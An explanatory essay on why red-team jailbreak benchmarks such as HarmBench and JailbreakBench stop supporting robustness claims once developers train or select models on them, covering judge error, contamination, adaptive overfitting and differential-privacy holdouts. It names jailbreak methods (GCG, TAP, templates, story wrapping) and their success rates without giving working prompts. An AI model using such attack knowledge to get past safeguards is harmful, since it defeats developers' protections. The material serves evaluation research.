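# When red-team benchmarks used in training stop supporting claims of robustness

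## What a red-team score measures and how training comes to depend on it

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With AI, this usually means trying to get a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to do something its developer has trained it to refuse, such as writing malware or planning a fraud. An attack that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. People did this work by hand at first, and many still do, but hand-made attacks yield anecdotes, and developers want numbers they can compare across models and over time. A red-team benchmark provides such a number, using a fixed set of harmful requests, attack prompts or attack scenarios and a rule for judging whether the system failed.

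Developers have since begun using these benchmarks to develop models as well as test them. They train automated attackers on the benchmarks, train defences against those attackers, and use the scores to choose between versions of a model. After that, a low failure rate could mean that the model resists attacks in general, or only that it resists the attacks this benchmark tests.

### Three public benchmarks

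AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 alongside a new attack, lists 520 short harmful requests, many of them near-duplicates. Other researchers quickly adopted it, but each group scored it differently. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine incompatible evaluation set-ups in earlier work and proposed a common one, *HarmBench*. It has 510 harmful "behaviours", 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. Of the text behaviours, 200 resemble AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with a background document, such as a voter profile that the model should use to write that voter a misleading personal email.

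Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) made *JailbreakBench* smaller, with 100 behaviours in ten categories, so that testing a new attack would be cheap. They took 18 behaviours from AdvBench and a total of 27 from HarmBench and a competition dataset it had absorbed, and wrote the other 55. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, because a model can score perfectly on the harmful half by refusing everything. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. The public list on the dataset site Hugging Face was last updated in September 2024.

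In all three the benchmark supplies the goal and the attacker supplies the wording. Most models now refuse a plain harmful request, so an attack method rewrites it, by wrapping it in a story, for instance, or adding a string of odd characters. The model answers, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer does the forbidden thing. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attack produced the forbidden behaviour. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, slightly simplified:

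ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour, g is the attack method that writes the N prompts x₁ to x_N, f is the model, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. A benchmark's headline figure averages this value over its behaviours. HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the resulting code has bugs, because the score is meant to measure whether the model refuses, not how competent it is.

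### Three things that move the number

Published ASRs often measure something other than what the formula defines. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that these rates usually give the share of *requests* on which the attacker succeeded, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow per request. If one try works with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. The 392 comes from a real comparison in which researchers reported 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival on the same model. They had judged the best of 392 responses per request for their own attack, but only a single response per request for the rival.

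An ASR is nearly impossible to interpret without the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a control that red-team papers tend to leave out. They sent 160 requests from an earlier study to a small Llama 2 model with no attack, raised the randomness of its answers, and sampled 50 answers to each request. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 31% for this model, using one response per request and a different judge.

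The score depends just as much on the choice of requests. With no attack, one of the HarmBench models complied with 1.0% of the standard requests and 48.0% of those that came with a background document. Both are correct ASRs for the same model. Some sets also contain requests that no sensible policy forbids. Among the 160 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten requests under "political activities" to be a clear violation of the policy it was meant to break.

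Then there is the judge. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The expected score is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Two models that both actually fail half the time can score 14 points apart solely because of the judge's errors, even if the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of safe answers on one model, that model scores 60%. If it flags 76% of successful attacks and 16% of safe answers on the other, that model scores 46%.

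A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it reads. Mazeika and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time on their own validation set. When Chao and colleagues tried it on 300 examples of theirs, a third of them harmless look-alikes, agreement fell to 78%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges, including this one, with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of attacked models, and found them on average barely better than guessing. But the human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore mainly measures how judges handle doubtful cases, not their overall agreement with humans. Doubtful cases accumulate when an attack takes thousands of tries and stops at the first positive verdict. In one comparison, the attack with the highest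 ASR dropped to the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) the model generates before the judge reads the answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older scoring rules. They fixed this number at 512, while JailbreakBench's default is 150.

### How a benchmark gets into training

The most direct way for training to depend on a red-team score is to train on the benchmark's items. Chao and colleagues published the successful attack prompts along with the benchmark and suggested using them as "an initial dataset for adversarial training", in which a model is trained on attacks so that it learns to refuse them. They expected this to make models safer, and it may well have, but it also means that test material and training material come in the same download.

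A benchmark can also enter training less directly, through an automated attacker. The developer gives the attacker the benchmark's requests, it rewrites each one until the target model complies, and the developer then trains the model to refuse the rewritten versions. The cycle repeats with the hardened model as the new target. Mazeika and colleagues built a defence called R2D2 this way. While the model trained, an existing attack, GCG, kept improving a pool of 180 attack prompts against it. Researchers also use benchmark requests as starting points for attackers when they aren't training a defence. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, started an automated attacker from 150 requests, half of them from JailbreakBench, and got more dangerous answers from all four target models than the unoptimised test had. If a developer trains on the output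 of such an attacker, the benchmark's original wording may never appear in the training data, although its subjects appear many times.

The third route is selection by benchmark score, which leaves no trace in the training data. A developer saves copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, runs the benchmark on each, and ships the one with the lowest ASR. Someone else uses the same score to set the threshold of a safety filter. A researcher tries five variants of a defence and writes up the one that scored best. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends HarmBench as "especially valuable for iterative safety training", but this repeated use is also the source of the problem.

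The benchmark designers anticipated some of these problems. HarmBench officially splits its behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning on the test behaviours or on anything that means the same. It also provides a separate judge for development, since an attack tuned against the final judge can learn to fool it. JailbreakBench bars submissions from using its judge for the same reason. These are good rules, but the test items are public (some developers keep private sets instead), so compliance rests on trust. Rules for individual teams also can't prevent selection across the whole field, where the methods that catch on are the ones that scored well on the same few hundred items. Some of that selection will have been based on noise. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that earlier robustness research outside language models progressed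 slowly partly because noisy evaluations hid the approaches that worked, and it predicts that the problem will be worse with language models.

### Four ways a low ASR can mislead

Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints, each with a true ASR of 10%, on the same 100 requests. If the checkpoints fail independently, the lowest of the ten scores will, by chance, average between 5% and 6%. The developer chooses that checkpoint and reports its score, but on fresh requests it still averages 10%. This is an example of adaptive overfitting, in which repeatedly consulting a test set and acting on the results produces a gain on that set that does not appear on fresh data from the same source.

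Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. For example, 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests came from AdvBench, so a team that trains on AdvBench and tests on JailbreakBench can contaminate its test without realizing it. If the model has learned to refuse those 18 requests and fails on 20% of the other 82, the team will report a failure rate of about 16%. Published attack prompts lose their value as tests in a related way. Chao and colleagues noted that after they released their prompts, the success rate of one group against OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. A low score with those prompts today would mainly show that the model's developers had already seen them.

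R2D2 illustrates distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of attacks in a test and the kinds met later. It was trained against an attack called GCG, which then succeeded 0% of the time on HarmBench's standard requests. That score was accurate, but it measured resistance only to GCG. On the same requests, TAP, in which a language model keeps rephrasing the request in ordinary prose, succeeded 76.5% of the time. Even TAP prompts prepared in advance against GPT-4, rather than R2D2, worked on 66.8% of the requests.

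Finally, an adaptive attacker changes strategy in response to the particular defence. On JailbreakBench, three attacks succeeded against Llama 2 on 0%, 0% and 3% of requests, and those results alone would have made the model look robust. A fourth attack, which used a hand-tuned prompt template, succeeded on 90%. Two of the first three did tailor their prompts to Llama 2, one by optimising against the model directly and the other by rewriting each prompt based on the model's replies, while the third used a fixed template. But each attack kept to a single method, so their low scores were weak evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker free to switch methods.

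A fresh set consists of new, unused items drawn by the same procedure as the old ones. It exposes adaptive overfitting and contamination, because their benefit disappears on unseen items. The reuse gap is the score on the reused set minus the score on the fresh set. Distribution shift and adaptive attackers can leave this gap at zero, because the fresh items are of the same kind as the old ones and use the same attacks. A developer could therefore pass a fresh-set check and still release a model that fails against a new attack technique.

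### What a low score could be evidence for

A robustness claim is a statement about how a system will behave under attacks that were not in the test. Papers and product announcements often slide between three statements of rising strength:

1. The system had a low ASR on these items.
2. It would have a low ASR on fresh items of the same kind.
3. It would have a low ASR against any attacker with a stated budget.

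The statement about these items records what happened, so it can be wrong only if the judge made an error. It is not a claim of robustness.

Applying a benchmark score to new items means inferring from a sample to a population, as when doctors apply a trial's results to patients in general. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers should therefore define the population by stating the distribution of requests, the criterion of success, and what the attacker may do. Red-team benchmarks seldom meet this standard. Several HarmBench researchers wrote its behaviours by hand after reading companies' usage policies, so the population is whatever those people would write next, which is awkward to sample from.

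The claim about any attacker with a stated budget concerns the worst case, whereas an ASR is an average over the attacks someone happened to run. Running more attacks can refute such a claim but can't establish it. Chao and colleagues tested defences by replaying prompts that had worked on the undefended model, and they note that the result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The budget also has to include all the resources the attacker uses. The attack that reached 90% on Llama 2 needed 25 queries per request on average, but that figure leaves out the queries used to design the template.

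For the claim about fresh items, and only for that one, there is a simple formula for the error. Assume that the n requests are independent draws from the population, that each either succeeds or fails, and that the developer fixed the system before running the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its expected value, then gives

P(|measured ASR − true ASR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

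Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

For n = 100, the size of JailbreakBench, this is about 14 percentage points. For n = 400, about the size of HarmBench's text set, it is about 7. Reducing it to one point would take more than 18,000 requests. Repeated attempts on the same request don't reduce it, because n counts requests, and near-duplicate requests add less information than distinct ones. Judge error adds further uncertainty, and increasing n does not remove it.

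Hoeffding's bound holds whatever the true failure rate is, so it is loose when the rate is close to zero. For the result developers most like to report, no failures at all, we can calculate an exact bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3%. A system with a perfect score on 100 requests could therefore still fail on one request in 34. This calculation applies only to a test used once, on a system chosen beforehand. It does not cover the best of ten checkpoints, because the developer chose that checkpoint by its score on the same 100 requests, and that score partly reflects luck.

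## Theory: how fast feedback from a test set can inflate a score

Hoeffding's inequality can cover the best of ten checkpoints after all, provided that no test score influenced any of the ten. For k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times the bound for a single model, because the probability that any of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Statisticians call this step the union bound. It gives

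P(at least one of k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the half-width:

ε = √( ln(2k/0.05) / (2n) )

The guarantee holds for all k scores at once, so it also holds for whichever model the developer picks after seeing them. The half-width grows slowly with the number of models, as the square root of log(k)/n. With n = 400, it is 6.8 percentage points for one model, 8.7 for ten, 10.2 for a hundred and 14.8 for a million.

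But developers rarely fix all their models in advance. They look at a score, change something and test again. Under this adaptive reuse, the worst-case error grows as the square root of k/n rather than of log(k)/n, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) explains. To hold the error steady while testing more models, a developer with fixed models needs a test set that grows with log k, while one who adapts to plain scores may need a test set that grows in proportion to k. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), the paper that opened the field, pointed out this contrast.

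Theorists usually work with accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right, so an inflated score is too high. On a red-team benchmark, a model gets an item right by not producing the forbidden behaviour, so an inflated accuracy means an attack success rate (ASR) that is too low.

### Why hiding the test items is not enough

Suppose a contest has 400 yes/no questions. The organiser keeps the answer key secret and tells each entrant only her score. An entrant submits a sheet of answers, then changes her answer to the first question and submits again. If the score rises by 1/400, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, she can learn the whole key in 401 submissions without reading the questions. Feldman and colleagues recount a 1963 result of Erdős and Rényi showing that she could do it with fewer, since on the order of n/log n exact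 scores are enough to determine the answers to n questions.

Now suppose the organiser made the key by flipping coins. On fresh questions from the same source, nobody can expect to do better than 50%, but the entrant's last sheet scores 100%, an error of 50 points. She has submitted 402 sheets, and putting k = 402 into the formula for the half-width gives only 11 points.

The formula fails because the union bound has to cover every model the developer might have ended up with, not just the ones she submitted. A different key would have produced different scores and so a different last sheet, and there are 2^400 possible keys. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the model is fixed and the test items are drawn at random. Once a score has shaped the model, the model depends on which items were drawn, and its results on those items no longer behave like results on a random sample. Allouah and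 Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, stress that this happens even when the test set is hidden and the training data contains no test examples. It is therefore a separate problem from contamination.

Statisticians encountered this problem long before machine-learning benchmarks existed. In 1983, Freedman simulated data in which the outcome was unrelated to any of the variables. He kept the variables that happened to look related to the outcome and ran a regression on them using the same data. This single round of selection was enough to produce statistically significant relationships where none existed.

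### The majority-vote attack

Changing one answer at a time works only if the organiser reports scores precisely enough to show a difference of 1/400. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper about machine-learning competitions, described an attack that survives a good deal of rounding. In a slightly strengthened form, it goes like this for a key of n coin flips:

1. Submit k answer sheets, each filled in at random.
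2. Whenever a sheet scores below half, flip every answer on it.
3. For each question, take the majority answer across the k sheets, and submit the result.

How well does the last sheet score? A random sheet's score is an average of n coin flips, so it has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), which is 2.5 points for n = 400. Flipping the losing sheets turns every deviation from 1/2 into a gain. For a normal distribution, the average size of a deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected score of a sheet after step 2 is therefore

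1/2 + 0.8 · 1/(2√n) = 1/2 + 0.4/√n

For n = 400 this is 52%. Since all questions are alike, it is also the probability that the sheet has the right answer to any given question.

Take one question and count the votes. The k sheets are independent, so the expected number of right votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The majority is right whenever the number of right votes exceeds k/2. Dividing the expected surplus by the standard deviation gives the probability of that:

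Φ( (0.4k/√n) / (√k/2) ) = Φ( 0.8 · √(k/n) )

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probability of a correct answer is the same for every question, so it is also the expected score of the final sheet. The table compares this score for n = 400 with what the entrant would get by keeping her best random sheet.

| Submissions before the last | Best single sheet | Majority sheet | True accuracy |
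|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55% | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 66% | 50% |
| 400 | 57% | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 90% | 50% |

The best single sheet barely improves between 100 and 1,000 submissions because it comes from a set of sheets fixed in advance. The k random sheets behind the majority sheet don't depend on any score either, so its whole gain comes from the one adaptive submission at the end. Dwork and colleagues noted in their 2014 paper that a single round of adaptivity is enough to make plain averages unreliable.

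Blum and Hardt's own version discards the losing sheets instead of flipping them. That leaves about half as many votes and lowers the score for 400 submissions from 79% to about 71%, but the inflation still grows as √(k/n). They proved that this rate holds even if each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, which is 5 percentage points for n = 400. They also ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. Under the scoring rule of the competition site Kaggle, the leaderboard showed strong progress, but the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

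The attack relies on the entrant not knowing the right answers, so it may not carry over to a red-team benchmark where the right response to every item is to refuse.

### Counting the feedback

The majority-vote attack uses only one bit of each score the organiser reports, namely whether it was below half. This suggests measuring reuse by how much information has come back from the test set, rather than by how many models were tested.

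Suppose that b bits of feedback reached the developer before she settled on a final model. Then, with 95% confidence, the model's measured score is within

ε = √( (b · ln 2 + ln(2/0.05)) / (2n) )

of its true score. The proof takes three steps.

1. There are at most 2^b different sequences of b bits.
2. Whatever rule the developer follows, each sequence leads her to one final model. So there are at most 2^b models she could end up with, and the rule determines this list before anyone draws the test items.
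3. The union bound applies to the whole list. The chance that any model on it has a score off by more than ε is at most 2^b · 2 · exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the formula.

Nobody has to write the rule down or even know what it is. It can include hunches, new training data and random choices, as long as nothing in it depends on the test items except through the b bits. Random choices can be treated as if the developer had made them all beforehand. The bound holds for each way they could have turned out, so it holds overall. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved the general version of this argument, which covers any bad outcome, not only a misleading average. Feldman and colleagues use the same counting for classifiers.

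For n = 400, the guarantee compares with the majority-vote attack as follows. The attack spends its b bits on b random sheets.

| Bits of feedback | Half-width of the guarantee | Expected inflation from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 30 points | 16 points |

Both columns grow roughly as the square root of b/n. The attack achieves about half of what the guarantee permits, so no guarantee can be much tighter without assumptions about the developer or the test.

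The earlier formula is a special case of this one. To choose the best of k fixed models, the developer only needs to learn which one scored highest, which takes log₂ k bits. Choosing the best of 1,024 fixed checkpoints therefore takes 10 bits, the same as asking ten yes/no questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers.

Exact scores reveal a lot by this measure. A score on 400 items has 401 possible values, or about 8.6 bits. After 33 exact scores, the half-width passes 50 points and the guarantee is worthless. Rounding to whole percentages helps only a little, since 101 possible values still take 6.7 bits. A yes/no question, such as whether the ASR is below 5%, reveals far less, at most one bit. Even then, the developer needs a larger test than usual. To keep the half-width at 10 points after 50 such answers, she would need about 1,900 items, almost five times the number of text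 items in HarmBench.

For a shared benchmark, b is hard to count. It includes the developer's own test runs and whatever she has learned from other teams' published results on the same items, since those results shaped her choice of method. If the items are public, she can learn everything about them without asking for a score, so b has no useful limit.

### Limits on any scoring method

So far the organiser has reported true scores, possibly rounded, but he could protect the test set better by answering less directly. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2014 that by adding suitable random noise to each answer, he can use n items to answer roughly n² adaptive questions accurately, compared with only about n if he reports plain averages. Two later designs, Thresholdout and the Ladder, limit what each answer reveals in other ways.

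Two theorems show that no practical method can accurately answer many more than n² questions from n samples if each question can depend on earlier answers. They concern statistical queries, which ask what share of a population has some property. A request for a model's score is a statistical query when, for example, it asks what share of harmful requests the model complies with. If the questioner fixes her queries in advance, n samples are enough to answer nearly exponentially many in n. For adaptive queries, which depend on earlier answers, Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method can stay accurate beyond slightly more than n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to the order of n², which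 matches what methods that add noise to the answers can achieve.

Both proofs construct a questioner who works out which items are in the scorer's sample. In Hardt and Ullman's construction, the questioner identifies the items one at a time, using about n² queries for each. When only a few remain unknown, the questioner asks a question on which the sample differs greatly from the population, and the scorer answers it incorrectly.

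To identify an item, she uses a fingerprinting code, which computer scientists invented to trace pirated films. The distributor puts a different pattern of watermarks in each copy, so that even if several pirates splice their copies together, the result can be traced to at least one of them. In the proof, the items in the scorer's sample correspond to the pirates, and his answers correspond to the spliced film. Steinke and Ullman's improvement was to use an interactive version of the code, which identifies all the pirates in one long exchange instead of starting again for each.

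A scorer might evaluate a query on items outside his sample, and then his answers would not reveal the sample. The questioner prevents this by encrypting the query so that the scorer can read its value only on items in his sample.

The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorems also require that the number of bits needed to describe an item grow faster than log n, because otherwise a large sample would contain nearly every possible item in the right proportions. If describing an item takes on the order of n² bits, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds without any cryptographic assumption, even for a scorer with unlimited computing power. These results describe how the limit grows with n but don't supply constants, so they don't imply that a test of 400 items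 can support 160,000 queries.

The least realistic assumption is that the questioner knows the population while the scorer does not. She even chooses it, and hides the encryption keys inside it. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia object in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) that someone who already knew the population would have little reason to ask about it. In their model, one party chooses the population and another, who receives no information from the first, asks the questions. Efficient methods still fail after about n² queries, but the proof now relies on public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption than one-way functions. They showed that any attack built like the known ones would need it too. This model removes the questioner's unfair advantage, although she still asks encrypted questions that no ordinary analyst would think of.

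### What the worst case leaves open

All of these results are worst-case bounds, not predictions of what ordinary developers do. Developers don't tune safety filters by submitting random answers. Feldman and colleagues remark that if the pessimistic rate described practice, the usual way of testing models would be much less useful than it is. Experience with vision benchmarks has also been fairly reassuring.

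Feldman and colleagues also tried to overfit on purpose to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images. Starting from a good existing model, their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries, while the coin-flip formula gives 10 points for the same n and k. One reason for the difference is that ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels, which makes lucky guesses rarer and overfitting slower. Red-team benchmarks lack this protection because they usually record only success or failure. Another reason is that a good model already gets most images right, leaving fewer uncertain answers to exploit. They think such elaborate attacks are unlikely to happen by accident, but note that the majority vote resembles standard ways of combining several models into one.

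Blum and Hardt suggest another reason ordinary reuse may do little harm. Many analysts use the test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best. Usually it doesn't, and because that result is expected, it gives them little information. In one Kaggle competition they examined, 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions, scored on 3,600 public test items. The leading submissions did slightly worse on those items than on the 8,400 that Kaggle had held back. Overfitting would have the opposite effect, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

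Allouah and Duchi found that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria. With a single ranking, only a new record changes what developers see. If users can weight the criteria freely, many more submissions can rank first under some weighting, and each one reveals information. For a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed to track the best score still grows only with log k. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k, the required size grows as √k, as it does when the scorer has to answer every adaptive query.

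They tested the idea on archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned every prompt to one of two existing models, and combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt had combined answer sheets. In one condition, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's results on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, with 250 trials per benchmark.

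Averaged over the four benchmarks, the final router ranked first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones in 49% of trials when feedback gave only overall records, and in 95% when it gave results by criterion. The 90th-percentile gap between reused and held-out scores rose from 4.1 to 8.4 points. The final router never ranked first on the held-out items. These were deliberate attacks with large budgets, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. A safety team that tracks JailbreakBench's ten categories separately, along with refusals of harmless requests, does get the more detailed kind of feedback.

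## Theory: mechanisms that keep a holdout usable

How much feedback reveals about a test depends on more than its length in bits. A score with enough random noise in it can take many bits to write down and still reveal almost nothing, while a single bit can reveal whether one particular request is in the test. Differential privacy measures how much an answer depends on any one item. It is the main tool for building a reusable holdout, a test set that developers can consult many times because each answer reveals so little about the test items.

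### Differential privacy

Computer scientists introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. A published statistic should come out much the same if someone swaps one person's record for another, so that nobody can learn much about that person from it. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one item, and for every set E of possible outputs,

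P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ E) + δ

Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the half-width of a confidence interval. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one item can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1.105, for instance raising it from 20% to 22.1%. The parameter δ allows for rare outcomes that break this limit, and is usually tiny, such as one in a million.

An exact score is not differentially private. If a model fails on 20 of 400 requests, its attack success rate (ASR) is 5%. Replacing one request that the model refused with one on which it fails raises the exact ASR to 5.25%, so the probability of reporting 5.25% jumps from 0 to 1.

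Adding Laplace noise to the score solves this. The Laplace distribution with scale b has density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), so shifting it by 1/400 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/(400b)). With b = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, the maximum factor is e^0.1, so the noisy score is (0.1, 0)-differentially private.

By the post-processing property of differential privacy, anything computed from a private output without going back to the data is private with the same ε and δ. A developer who sees only private scores can therefore retrain her model, write new attacks or follow a hunch, and the resulting model is still private with respect to the test set.

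Privacy also survives composition, at a price. If a scorer gives k answers, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, then all of them together are (kε, kδ)-differentially private, even if each question depends on earlier answers. A sharper theorem, for any δ′ > 0, gives (ε′, kδ + δ′) with

ε′ = √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

For 100 answers with ε = 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total of 1, while the sharper formula gives about 0.54 when δ′ is one in a million. When ε is small, the total from the sharper formula grows roughly as the square root of the number of answers.

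Statisticians have known since the 1970s that a learning procedure cannot overfit much if changing one data point barely changes its result. But Dwork and colleagues point out that the older definitions of this stability lack composition, meaning that several stable procedures may be unstable together when each depends on the one before it. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that post-processing and composition let designers build an interactive scorer from separate private components.

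### Why private feedback limits overfitting

Suppose a developer chooses a final model after seeing only private scores. We can then compare the model's result on a single test request, say number 17, with its true attack success rate (ASR).

1. Replace request 17 with a new one from the same source and imagine the whole development process running again. By the definition of privacy, no set of possible final models becomes more likely or less likely by more than a factor of e^ε, plus δ.
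2. In the imagined run, the original request 17 played no part, so it is a fresh request for the final model. The chance that the model fails on it equals the model's expected true ASR.
3. In the real run, the chance that the final model fails on request 17 can therefore differ from the expected true ASR only by a factor of e^ε, plus δ.
4. The same holds for every other request. Averaging over all of them shows that the expected measured ASR and the expected true ASR differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ.

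For ε = 0.05, this limits the average inflation to about 5 percentage points. The limit holds however the developer works, as long as the test items are independent draws from one population.

The swapping argument has a gap. It concerns an average over many imaginary test sets, where large errors in opposite directions could cancel out, while a developer has only one test set. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) closed the gap with a thought experiment. An observer who knows every model's true ASR watches many developers, each with a separate test set, and picks the score furthest from the truth. Since the observer only processes private outputs, the choice is private too, and a version of the swapping argument applies to it. If each developer had even a modest chance of a badly misleading score, an observer who watched enough of them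 would nearly always find one, and the swapping argument rules that out.

According to the transfer theorem, if a scorer's answers are private and close to the exact scores on the holdout, they are also close to the true values in the population. Dwork and colleagues proved a first version in 2014, and Bassily and colleagues later proved one with the best possible dependence on the privacy parameters.

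Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, found a simpler proof. They imagine replacing the actual test set, after the scorer has given all its answers, with one drawn at random from all the test sets that could have led to the same answers, weighted by how likely each is. The replacement can't be distinguished from the original using the record of questions and answers, so the answers must usually be close to the exact scores on the replacement too. Because the scorer gave those answers before the replacement was drawn, they can fit a randomly chosen replacement only if they are close to the average score over all the candidates. Privacy keeps that average close to the true value, because the answers reveal so little about which items were in the test.

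In their version, suppose that with probability at least 1 − β all the answers are within τ of the exact holdout scores, and that the whole exchange is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Then for any positive c and d,

P(some answer is off by more than τ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d) ≤ β/c + δ/d

The term τ accounts for the noise the scorer added, and e^ε − 1 accounts for the overfitting that is still possible under the privacy guarantee. Whoever does the calculation can choose the small margins c and d.

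### How many items a private scorer needs

More noise gives better privacy but less accurate answers, and balancing the two gives the required test size. Suppose the scorer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each of k answers. One item can shift an exact score by at most 1/n, so, leaving out logarithmic factors, composition gives ε ≈ √k/(nσ). To keep the total error near τ, both σ and ε have to be about τ. Setting σ = τ and solving √k/(nτ) = τ gives

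n ≈ √k / τ²

By comparison, exact scores require about k/τ² items in the worst case. Bassily and colleagues show that no differentially private scorer can improve on the √k/τ² rate for this kind of question, so any large gain requires a different approach. Slower private methods can answer far more than n² questions, but their running time grows with the number of possible items, which makes them infeasible for requests written in ordinary language.

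These rates omit large constant factors. The simplest alternative is to split the data and use a fresh portion for each question, which requires no theory beyond Hoeffding's inequality. Jung and colleagues observed that the literature had little effect on practice, mainly because its guarantees beat splitting only when the dataset was enormous. Their proof improved the constants considerably. The table shows how many items their formula requires to keep every answer within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence.

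| Adaptive questions | Items if each question gets fresh data | Items with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41,000 | 80,000 |
| 300 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| 1,000 | 530,000 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 million | 930,000 |

Adding noise to the answers requires less data than splitting the holdout only beyond about 300 questions, at which point either method needs about 140,000 requests. HarmBench has 400 text requests. For a single question on 400 requests, the formula for the noise method guarantees only that the answer is within about 40 percentage points of the truth, while Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 7 points for a plain average.

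### Thresholdout

A developer who asks for a holdout score often just wants to know whether a result on her training data generalizes. If the training and holdout scores agree, the scorer can confirm the result while revealing almost nothing about the holdout. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues designed in 2015, works this way.

The developer has full access to the training set but can consult the holdout only through the algorithm. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, then adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T to get a working threshold. For each query, such as a model's ASR, Thresholdout does the following:

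1. It computes the average on the training set and the average on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between them with the working threshold plus fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ.
3. If the gap is no larger, it returns the *training* average. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the working threshold.
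5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose T is 4 points. For a filter with an ASR of 6% on the training attacks and 8% on the holdout, the mechanism will probably return 6%. For one with 2% and 14%, it will return something near 14% and use up one unit of the developer's budget. Without noise in the comparison, she could adjust a query until the answer flipped and work out the exact holdout score from that.

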